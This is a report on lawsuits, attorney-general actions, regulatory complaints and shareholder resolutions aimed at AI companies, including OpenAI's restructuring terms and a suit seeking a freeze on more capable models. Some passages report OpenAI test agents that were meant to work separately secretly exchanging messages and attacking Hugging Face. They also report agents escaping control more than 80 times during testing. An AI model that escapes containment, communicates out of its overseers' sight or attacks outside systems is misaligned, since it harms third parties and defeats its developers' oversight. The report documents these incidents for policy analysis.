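Courts usually exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. But a party can generally use its opponent's own statements, and Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with pages of them. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Elon Musk of SpaceX has spoken of "civilization destruction", and a Google DeepMind paper describes harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". In a milder quotation, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg lists misuse and loss of control among "many important concerns".

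Interviews are weak evidence that a danger is real. Some of these interviews are ten years old, and critics quoted in The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) dismiss such warnings as "fear-mongering" or a calculated appeal to investors.

Anthropic's registration statement, the document a company files with US securities regulators before selling shares to the public, is better evidence. In an amendment filed two days before the suit, Anthropic warned that an AI catastrophe could do more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. Investors can sue over false statements in such a document, so Anthropic would find it awkward to tell a judge that it was exaggerating. But it can argue that lawyers list every risk they can think of in these documents to protect the company from investor lawsuits.

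### How the companies could defend themselves

As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no judge had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny. Meta declined to comment.

The companies will probably call the harm speculative. Microsoft made a similar argument in an earlier privacy suit, saying the plaintiffs had identified no harm of their own, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft says AI data privacy lawsuit 'devotes 198 pages to doomsday hyperbole'*. Amodei's 25 percent estimate shows why the argument could work, because it covered the future of AI as a whole and had no deadline. Spread evenly over 20 years, that risk is about 1.4 percent a year for all the world's developers together. A judge who asks whether a catastrophe is likely in the next few years will say no. The plaintiffs need a judge who also considers how severe the harm would be, and who finds 1.4 percent a year intolerable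 when everyone might die.

The break-ins did happen, but they do more to justify an order to contain AI agents properly than a much broader ban on every more capable model. Hetzscholdt also objects that the plaintiffs assume developers can't control a model they don't fully understand. Nobody can predict aircraft or medicines perfectly either, and people use them because others have assessed and limited the risks. The plaintiffs can reply that regulators must approve a new aircraft or medicine before anyone sells it, while California sets no safety standard for a new model.

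Free speech is a stronger defence than it may look. The judge in the Garcia case left open whether a chatbot's output is speech, but a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Judges are especially hostile to orders that forbid speech in advance. The nonprofits can answer that they object to what the models do, and that breaking into a server isn't speech. But the order they want would also cover a model whose only improvement is that it writes better essays.

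Federal pre-emption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law, is a weaker argument for now. Congress has not regulated the technology, and President Trump has encouraged the companies to police themselves, as ABC News reports. His preference does not override state law, but a new federal statute could, so the plaintiffs might lose their case because Congress had acted on their concerns. The companies may also object to one state's judge halting a national industry, though four of the five have their headquarters in California. The federal government could also intervene, as it did in the Southaven turbine case.

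The biggest obstacle is probably the requested freeze itself, because California judges can decline cases under the state's Unfair Competition Law that would make them act as a regulator or settle complex economic policy. To police the freeze, a judge would have to decide whether a new model that codes better but reasons worse than the old one is "more capable", and do this for five companies, perhaps for years. Because the freeze has a cut-off date, a judge who ruled for the plaintiffs in 2029 would also have to order the withdrawal of three years of products if the companies kept releasing models during the case. Developers outside the case, including those in China, could continue to build more capable models.

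The companies can add that California's legislature considered catastrophic risk when it passed SB 53, and chose safety frameworks and incident reports over a ban. But in *Cel-Tech* (1999), the California Supreme Court said that although plaintiffs can't use the UCL against conduct the legislature has permitted, failing to prohibit something is different from permitting it. OpenAI and Anthropic can also point to the White House accord they signed on 29 September, which asks companies to commission outside safety checks. EconoTimes notes that it includes no mandatory timeline or sanction, so the plaintiffs will cite the accord as evidence for their own case.

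Outside opinion before the filing was cautious. The lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* answered "not so fast". *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, a non-lawyer's case for such a suit, points to existing laws on public nuisance and reckless endangerment but concedes that the bar seems high. After the filing, Hetzscholdt found the evidence of safety problems increasingly persuasive but the argument for this particular injunction "considerably more difficult". That assessment seems right. A court is unlikely to order a complete freeze, but an order about agents that attack outside systems is at least the kind that courts issue.

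### Orders with conditions

Florida has made a request that a judge could grant more easily. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs sued OpenAI in June 2026, calling ChatGPT a public nuisance. On 28 September the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) quotes the motion's claim that OpenAI and Altman "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". The motion was still pending in mid-November.

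After Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier filed his motion, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards in place. The motion did not cause the pause, because news of the pause was public by 26 September, two days before he filed.

In October eight states asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values, Claims Journal reports. The company could keep working if it met this condition, but someone would have to decide whether it had, and no accepted test can show that a model is aligned with human values. Florida's condition, review by outside experts, is more practical because a judge can check that the review took place without evaluating the model.

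So far, courts have granted much smaller requests than a halt to development, such as the April order that kept one alleged stalker's ChatGPT account locked. In a separate case, Musk asked the US District Court for the Northern District of California to stop OpenAI from taking further steps towards for-profit control. The judge refused in the court's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*.

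Some executives might not mind losing a lawsuit that forced them to slow down. Several have supported a slowdown, but agreeing on one with competitors is legally risky. On 18 September four paying users filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of making such an agreement, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). They say the slowdown violates antitrust law and makes their subscriptions less valuable. Companies that each obey a judge's order are not conspiring with one another, and none would have to worry that the others bound by it were racing ahead.

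### What the plaintiffs could gain without winning

A losing case can still bring out evidence. In California state courts, discovery can begin soon after the companies receive the complaint, before a ruling on whether the claims are legally sound. The nonprofits could demand incident logs, containment test results and internal estimates of catastrophic risk. They could ask executives under oath whether they believe their public statements. Musk's case continued after the judge refused the injunction, and in 2025 the case led to the release of sworn testimony by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, about the board's attempt to remove Altman.

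The companies can delay or narrow discovery. California lets defendants ask a judge to strike a suit that targets their speech, and filing that motion freezes discovery until the judge decides. The law exempts some public-interest suits, so the two sides could argue for months over whether this one qualifies. Defendants can also ask to keep trade secrets sealed, and they can shield their most senior executives from questioning unless those executives personally know something that others don't. The plaintiffs have a decent reply on that last point, since only Altman can explain what he meant.

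A settlement could achieve more. Like the attorneys general who negotiated with Meta, the nonprofits can insist on a change in conduct, such as a promise to let outsiders test each new model before release. Such a promise, if enforceable, would be grade 3 and closer to frontier safety practices than anything the damages suits have produced.

California courts can make a defendant pay the plaintiffs' legal fees even without a settlement or a judgment, if the lawsuit led the defendant to give them the main thing they wanted. The plaintiffs have to show that their case had merit and was a substantial reason for the change. If a company tightened its practices and the nonprofits then claimed their fees, a judge would have to consider evidence from both sides and rule on whether the lawsuit had led to the change.

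None of this has happened yet. Based on the record through mid-November, the suit and Florida's motion are both grade 0. The nonprofits may spend the first year or more defending their right to sue. California's attorney general could bring the same UCL claims without having to show any loss.

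## What have complaints to attorneys general and regulators achieved?

On 16 November 2026, four days after the nonprofits sued, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a similar claim against OpenAI alone. He argues that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by testing dangerous models without proper safeguards, and he wants a court to order changes to the company's practices and impose civil penalties (Lecher 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*). Unlike the nonprofits, he doesn't have to show a loss of his own.

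The main reason to complain to a public enforcer is that a complaint requires little more than the time to write it, and an official who takes it up can subpoena documents and use the power to sue as leverage in negotiations. But the official, not the group, then decides whether to act, what to demand and when to settle, and may keep the investigation secret.

Charity law makes outsiders especially dependent on officials, because a nonprofit has no shareholders to sue its directors and the people it is supposed to help usually can't sue either. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents those beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

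### The campaign over OpenAI's conversion

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control, with a cap on investors' returns. In 2024 it planned to end that control, which would make it easier to raise money.

In January 2024, Public Citizen asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to examine whether OpenAI was still acting as a charity. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news of OpenAI's restructuring plan broke. Bonta's office also sent OpenAI questions about its assets and restructuring, with answers due by 8 January 2025, according to The Markup (2025).

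A coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups, now called EyesOnOpenAI, wrote to Bonta three weeks after that deadline. OpenAI planned to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that balances a stated public purpose against its shareholders' interests. The letter, the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025), argued that the plan violated charitable trust law because a charity's assets must serve its charitable purpose alone.

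On 9 April the coalition, which by then had about 60 members, filed a formal petition that obliged Bonta to respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). Two weeks later, former OpenAI employees, Nobel laureates and legal scholars published a letter under the name "Not For Private Gain", asking both attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in charge.

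OpenAI changed its plan on 5 May. The business would still become a public benefit corporation, but the nonprofit would control it. OpenAI said it made this decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. Ten days later, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) said the petition contained "serious misconceptions".

The attorneys general still had to decide whether to accept the new plan. Writing for the coalition, Aguilar and Bracy (2025) urged Bonta in *Why California’s attorney general must continue the investigation into OpenAI* to continue his investigation despite the announcement. In September, Bonta and Jennings also wrote to OpenAI about children's safety. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Bonta noted that the pending restructuring gave the company another incentive to make changes. Both officials agreed to the restructuring,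 with conditions, at the end of October.

### What the 2025 terms require

The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) between the California Attorney General's Office and OpenAI contains Bonta's conditions, and Jennings obtained similar ones. The nonprofit keeps special shares that give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove directors.

On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". Suppose a new model would earn $2 billion in its first year but has done badly in a safety test. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the $2 billion against the danger, but OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the money.

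The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and deploys models. It can require measures to reduce a risk, including halting a release, even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The company must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over its safety and security actions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors.

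The nonprofit must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, weaker rights for its special shares or a headquarters outside California. He must also be told in advance of any material change to the committee's authority. The notice gives him time to go to court, but the memorandum doesn't require his consent. Senior company officials must be available to meet with his office every quarter.

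Bonta can enforce these terms in San Francisco Superior Court, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without his consent, so they are grade 3. The campaigners can't enforce them, and the memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. Some of the terms preserved powers the committee already had. It "has and will continue to have" the power to halt releases, and its approval right has to be "consistent with current practice". The main gain was that these powers became harder for OpenAI to take away.

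### What the campaigners did not get

The coalition had asked for much more. In a petition published by the San Francisco Foundation, it urged Bonta to sue OpenAI, halt the restructuring while he dealt with the alleged abuse of charitable assets, and move those assets to independent nonprofits. California had a precedent from the 1990s, when the insurer Blue Cross of California became a for-profit company and its value went to two new health foundations.

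California Attorney General Rob Bonta did not sue OpenAI or transfer its charitable assets to another nonprofit. OpenAI's own nonprofit received a 26 percent stake in the company, then worth about $130 billion, and OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns.

Opinions of the deal depended on how much people trusted the nonprofit's directors. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that their control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that the deal was meant to give the safety committee a "pretty active role". Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the result a "substantial improvement" on the original plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable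 mission.

Weissman had a point about the boards. In September 2026, all ten of the nonprofit's directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The terms required only one more director to serve on the nonprofit's board alone, and gave OpenAI a year to arrange it. Directors who approve a launch on the company's board are unlikely to overrule that decision later on the nonprofit's board.

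In May 2026 the coalition asked Bonta to revisit the agreement. It wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of whether OpenAI's governance prevents conflicts of interest (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). It also asked him to investigate a contract between OpenAI and the chip company Cerebras (Russell, *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*). Bonta has not publicly reopened the agreement.

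### Who changed OpenAI's mind?

The coalition describes itself as one of the "driving forces" behind Bonta's investigation, but the dates don't support this claim well. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) gives the investigation's length as a year and a half, so it began around April 2024, about nine months before the coalition's letter. Public Citizen's request came three months before the investigation began and is a more plausible trigger. Jennings's office said she had acted on news of the plan.

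The attorneys general had their own powers and considerable leverage. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made half of a $40 billion investment conditional on the restructuring, so a long legal fight with either state could have cost OpenAI billions. Jennings's office credits "engagement and prompting" by the two officials for the change of plan, and OpenAI agreed that they had influenced it.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money in its early years, was also putting pressure on it at the same time. He sued in 2024, alleging that its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. In March 2025 a federal judge refused his request for an injunction but offered an early trial on the conversion. When OpenAI changed course two months later, it therefore still faced the risk that a court would undo its plan. Bonta's office declined to join the suit, so the office's terms were not simply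 an extension of Musk's case. The trial, in the spring of 2026, did not undo the restructuring, which was still in place that September.

Delaware would probably have resisted OpenAI's plan even if no nonprofit had written a letter. The campaigners gave officials legal arguments and made a quiet approval politically awkward, and OpenAI mentioned civic leaders when it changed its plan. There is strong evidence that the attorneys general influenced the decision to keep the nonprofit in control, and moderate evidence that the campaigners did. The evidence that campaigners influenced the particular safety terms is weaker, because the officials negotiated those in private.

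### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Some nonprofits also joined the dispute in Musk's case, which exposed them to subpoenas from OpenAI. In December 2024 Encode, an AI policy group founded by young people, asked to file a brief supporting Musk's request to block the conversion. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and at least six other nonprofits that had criticised it, including the San Francisco Foundation and the Midas Project, a small watchdog group.

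OpenAI's explanation was that Musk might be funding or coordinating its critics. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said Encode's brief raised reasonable questions about who was behind the group. Encode said Musk had not funded it.

A defendant may reasonably ask whether its opponent is funding an outside campaign. But Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the subpoena also asked for private messages about SB 53, a bill then before California's legislature that was not part of Musk's case. The Midas Project said OpenAI had asked for its communications about the restructuring with journalists, congressional offices and former employees.

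Even a subpoena that a judge later narrows can mean weeks of work and legal fees for a small group. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said insurers had refused to cover the group because of the dispute. The subpoenas did not silence Encode, whose staff helped write the most detailed public review of whether OpenAI is keeping its promises.

### The terms and the Hugging Face attack

Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed 20 OpenAI commitments in September 2026. It rated five as met, eight as presumably met, one as partly met and three as potentially broken, including the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety matters. One was uncertain and two were not yet due. The reviewers are campaigners and had only public information, so "presumably met" often means that nobody outside OpenAI can check.

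The best evidence that the safety committee has had an effect comes from Musk's trial. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He said nobody had pushed back. A delayed release is a change in frontier safety practices, so it counts as grade 2. But the public doesn't know when or why the delays happened. The committee also had this power before Bonta and Jennings wrote it into their terms, so the terms protected the power but didn't necessarily cause the delays.

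The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is harder to reconcile with close oversight. OpenAI was testing unreleased models when about 1,200 of its agents, which were supposed to work separately, found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 took part in the attack. Not For Private Gain's account, based largely on OpenAI's technical report, describes several chances the company had to stop it. On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that halting it was unnecessary. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed its hacking tests three days later.

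OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack, but not whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings. It also has not published the contract that defines the committee's approval right. The contract's terms matter because these models were still in testing. The memorandum specifically mentions halting a release, but whether the committee must also approve a risky test depends on how OpenAI interprets "safety and security".

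Fifteen states that had no part in the 2025 deal demanded answers from OpenAI on 3 August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

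Bonta then sued the company and the nonprofit that is supposed to oversee it. The cover page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, not a breach of the memorandum. Neither Bonta nor Jennings has publicly gone to court to enforce the 2025 terms.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to provide details of every incident. He says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. If so, the meetings and "timely information" promised in the memorandum did not give him what he needed. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found (Barmann,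 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI*). He added that the company would keep working with Bonta's office.

The suit has not yet changed OpenAI's practices, so it is grade 0. It also provides little evidence about how effective complaints are, because an attack on another company, which Hugging Face had reported to the police, gave Bonta enough reason to act without them.

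### An alleged breach of SB 53

Bonta has said less about a complaint that depended on a close reading of OpenAI's own safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The law forbids large developers to break their own safety frameworks. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as "high". According to the Midas Project, the framework required protections at that level against a model that pursues aims its developers don't want, even when only employees can use it. OpenAI had released the model without all of those protections.

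OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it intended the extra protections only for models that could also work independently for long periods. This explanation is grade 1. Bonta's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty has become public.

Three months later OpenAI published a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI commits in the older framework to working with outside parties on testing, but in the new one it "may solicit and obtain input". The older framework covers models that only employees use, and the new one mostly covers models released to customers. OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 if it violates the new framework.

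The Midas Project's allegation may have led OpenAI to promise less where the state can enforce its promises. The only evidence is the timing, and the EU's power to fine developers, which began in August, is another good reason to have a separate compliance document. Either way, a law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to make vaguer ones.

### Privacy complaints in Europe

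European law gives complainants a stronger position. Anyone can complain to a data-protection authority about the use of their personal data, or have a nonprofit act for them, and the authority has to handle the complaint. The authority can order a company to change its practices or fine it up to 4 percent of its worldwide revenue.

The Austrian nonprofit noyb has used this procedure against OpenAI twice. In April 2024 it complained in Austria that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI would not correct it. The Austrian authority passed the case to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base. In March 2025 noyb complained in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. OpenAI had already updated ChatGPT to search the web by then, and ChatGPT no longer repeated the false claim, so the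 complaint did not cause that change. Neither case has led to a publicly announced fine.

Italy's regulator acted faster and on its own initiative. It blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 and lifted the block four weeks later, after OpenAI added an age check, clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data. The block clearly caused these changes, which are grade 2. In December 2024 the regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, mainly for training on personal data without a proper legal basis. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

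Regulators can also fail to collect the fines they impose. After noyb and other groups complained about Clearview AI in 2021, authorities in France, Italy and Greece each fined the company €20 million. Clearview has no offices in the EU and has largely ignored the fines.

noyb's most effective complaints were against Meta. On 6 June 2024 it asked authorities in 11 European countries to stop the company from training AI on years of Facebook and Instagram posts. Eight days later Meta paused the plan at the request of Ireland's regulator. The Irish regulator had already been talking to Meta, but had not stopped the plan until the complaints arrived, so noyb probably deserves a good share of the credit. The pause is grade 2, and it lasted almost a year. Meta began training on Europeans' public posts in May 2025, after a court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request to block it.

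## Do shareholder resolutions move AI companies?

An investor in a public company can raise a concern without waiting for an official to take it up. On 8 December 2026, Microsoft's shareholders are due to vote on a proposal from a Catholic religious order and 55 other investors, who want to know whether armies misuse the company's technology. The proposal is advisory, so Microsoft wouldn't have to act on it even if a majority of shareholders supported it.

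### How a resolution reaches a vote

SEC Rule 14a-8 lets even small shareholders submit proposals. An investor must have held $25,000 of voting shares for a year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. The proposal and its supporting argument together can't exceed 500 words. The deadline is about four months before the anniversary of the company's last proxy statement, the document that tells shareholders what they will vote on.

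The company can print the proposal with a reply from the board, or try to exclude it, for example by arguing that it concerns ordinary business. It can also negotiate with the filer. If it offers enough, perhaps a new report or a change of policy, the filer withdraws the proposal before it goes to a vote.

Companies have become less willing to make such deals. Mishra's *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* cites figures from ISS, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. Filers withdrew 54 environmental and social proposals in the season to June 2026, down from 132 a year earlier. They also filed fewer proposals, but the share withdrawn still fell from 27 to 20 percent. Mishra suggests this is probably because companies now expect these proposals to attract few votes, so they have less to fear from a ballot.

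Most shareholder proposals that reach a vote lose, and a board can usually ignore one that wins. But investors have obtained changes this way. *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (Raimonde, 2026) credits shareholder campaigns with prompting FedEx to review its severance policies for executives and helping persuade Netflix to put its directors up for election every year. Kelly Poole of As You Sow, a nonprofit that files climate proposals at technology companies, told Raimonde that a proposal's share of the vote matters less than the chance to warn other investors. Directors also learn from a large minority vote that some of the people who re-elect them are unhappy.

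The percentage of votes a proposal wins matters to a filer who wants to try again. A company can exclude a repeat proposal for three years if support was below 5 percent on the first vote, 15 percent on the second or 25 percent on any later one.

### Falling support for AI proposals

AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta won an average of 21.4 percent of the vote in 2024, 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by the proxy adviser Glass Lewis. Glass Lewis counted ten or more of these proposals for the first time in 2026. *The 2026 Proxy Season*, by Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, found 20 AI proposals across US companies, with median support of about 10 percent and no majorities.

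AI proposals that returned to the ballot in 2026 did about as well as before. Support for a report on the data that companies use to train AI went from 9.9 to 10.2 percent at Meta and stayed at about 12 percent at Alphabet. At Amazon, support for a request to explain how the company will meet its climate targets while building data centres for AI slipped from 20.1 to 18.4 percent, still the highest for any AI proposal at the three companies. Much of the latest fall in average support therefore probably comes from new, less popular proposals rather than from investors losing interest in AI. One new proposal, which asked Amazon to set up an AI advisory council focused on workers, won 0.001 percent.

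The steeper fall after 2024 is harder to explain. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which vote on behalf of millions of savers, have become less willing to support environmental and social proposals in general. Some investors also think companies already disclose enough. Glass Lewis found investors particularly reluctant to tell a board how to organise its oversight of AI unless the filer had identified a clear problem.

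### Alphabet's votes without the founders' shares

At Alphabet and Meta, the published vote percentages understate outside investors' support for shareholder resolutions. Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares carry ten, and its Class C shares carry none. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists 835,779,041 Class B shares, which carry about 8.36 billion votes and are held almost entirely by insiders. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control almost 53 percent of all votes, enough to defeat any proposal.

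The vote on the training-data proposal in June 2026 shows how much difference this makes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells access to securities filings, takes its counts from the Form 8-K in which Alphabet reported the results. Shareholders cast 1,511 million votes for the proposal, out of 12,370 million for, against or abstaining. The official result was therefore

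1,511 ÷ 12,370 = 12.2 percent.

Without the 8,358 million Class B votes, it becomes

1,511 ÷ (12,370 − 8,358) = about 38 percent.

Alphabet doesn't publish results by share class, so this estimate assumes that every Class B holder voted against the proposal. That assumption produces the highest possible figure for outside support, although the analysis calls it conservative. Directors and executives hold about 92 percent of the Class B shares and very likely followed the board's recommendation. Support among Class A holders was about 21 percent if the holders of the other 8 percent all voted for the proposal, and about 32 percent if they didn't vote.

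The same method gives these results for other proposals at the meeting:

| Proposal | Official result | Estimate without Class B |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for every share | 31.1% | 96% |
| Report on AI training data | 12.2% | 38% |
| Outside review of AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 29% |
| Report on customer data, including government use | 6.0% | 19% |
| AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11% |
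| Report on water use and AI | 1.5% | 5% |

Class A holders cast about 4 billion votes, or 32 percent of the total. A proposal they all supported would still have lost by more than two to one. The proposal for equal voting rights received close to 32 percent, and it can't succeed unless the founders agree to give up their control.

The founders' votes can also keep a proposal from coming back. The training-data request won 12 percent in its second vote at Alphabet, below the 15 percent it needed. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* lists it as eligible to return in 2027, but under the current rule Alphabet could exclude it, even if more than a third of outside votes favoured it.

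### Investors and the military use of AI

The best-organised recent campaigns have concerned what governments do with AI and cloud services. Before Alphabet's shareholder meeting, more than 40 investors led by Zevin Asset Management asked the company to report on whether gaps in its policies could let customers use its products for surveillance, censorship or targeting. *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) describes their concern about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. The investors wanted to know whether Google can see how a government uses its tools, and whether the company would step in if it found misuse. In 2025 Alphabet had dropped its pledge not to pursue AI for weapons and certain kinds of surveillance, which made the investors more worried about its contract terms.

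The coalition managed $1.15 trillion, but its members directly held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet shares, roughly 0.05 percent of the company. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, then announced that it would also vote for the proposal. The proposal received 6 percent of the vote, or at most 19 percent without the Class B votes. The board had replied that its existing privacy rules and disclosures were enough. On the public record, the proposal rates grade 0.

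A similar campaign did better at Microsoft, where no founder holds extra votes. A proposal asking the company to assess whether its human-rights checks work won more than 26 percent of the vote in December 2025. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a statement supporting the repeat proposal, says the new filers hold more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, up from $80 million for the previous year's filers. The proposal asks whether customers such as armies are using Microsoft's AI and cloud services to violate human rights or the laws of war.

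In June 2026, six months after the first vote, Microsoft published a summary of its review of how the Israeli military had used its cloud. This counts as disclosure, which is grade 1. Investor Advocates for Social Justice complains that in the summary Microsoft didn't explain the review's methods, say whether surveillance data had helped to choose targets in Gaza, or set deadlines for the actions it promised. The evidence that the resolution produced even this disclosure is weak. Microsoft had promised in August 2025, months before shareholders voted, to publish the findings, and it had already withdrawn some services from an Israeli military unit. The vote may, however, have made it harder for the company to drop the matter.

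### The committee that came from a lawsuit

Alphabet's board created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. In Alphabet's proxy statement, the board's chair, John Hennessy, calls the committee a sign of the directors' "commitment to robust oversight". The board also cited the committee as a reason to reject Proposal 12, in which the pension plan of the United Church of Canada asked the board to make the audit committee formally responsible for AI. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* suggests that Proposal 12 was the only proposal that changed what the company did, and that it had this effect before the vote.

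According to court records, however, the committee was a term of a settlement with two public pension funds, one for Detroit's police and firefighters and the other for employees of Bucks County, Pennsylvania. The funds had brought a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue a company's leaders on the company's behalf. Scott+Scott's *Co-Lead Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2025), written by the funds' lawyers, sets out the history. In 2021 the funds used a Delaware law to demand internal board documents about Google's compliance with antitrust law. They then sued, alleging that Alphabet's leaders had ignored the growing danger of antitrust cases for more than a decade. Their lawyers reviewed more than 1.1 million pages that Google had already given to the Texas attorney general.

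The two sides in the lawsuit reached a preliminary settlement in April 2025, and Insurance Journal reported the plan for a separate risk committee that June. The Canadian pension plan's proposal went to a vote a year later, and its supporting statement mentions the settlement. The lawsuit is therefore the best explanation for the committee.

Alphabet also agreed to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025), the judge pointed out that this total includes money Alphabet would have spent anyway. Her final judgment of 22 October 2025 kept the court's power to enforce the deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025). The committee is therefore grade 3, with strong attribution to the suit.

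The settlement's value for AI safety is much less certain, because the funds sued over antitrust and the settlement was designed to improve legal compliance. The committee met once in 2025 and, according to Alphabet, considers AI risks "as needed".

The votes on AI have not produced anything comparable. When Vancity Investment Management, a Canadian firm, asked Alphabet to commission an outside review of AI-generated misinformation, investors did not get a new review. The board instead gave them a convenient summary of the company's existing safeguards, including more than 350 exercises in which staff had tried to make its models misbehave. Alphabet had already published that figure two months earlier.

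### The federal rule may disappear

A company that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal used to ask staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) whether they agreed that it had legal grounds. On 17 November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop giving their views on nearly all of these requests for the 2026 season. They cited a backlog after that autumn's government shutdown and the guidance already available to companies. A company still had to give notice, but it could now get a letter of no objection by stating that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion. Zepralka and colleagues count 158 such letters among about 191 notices.

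The lack of SEC staff review in 2026 had a severe effect at Amazon. In 2025 the company tried to exclude twelve shareholder proposals. SEC staff agreed that it could exclude five, filers withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot. Glass Lewis thinks the missing review made a significant difference.

Alphabet gave notice that it would exclude only one proposal, Meta gave no such notice, and companies across the market still excluded roughly one in five environmental and social proposals. Filers can still sue to get a proposal back on the ballot, and the risk of a lawsuit made some companies cautious about exclusions. But a lawsuit costs far more than a letter to the SEC, which puts small filers at a disadvantage.

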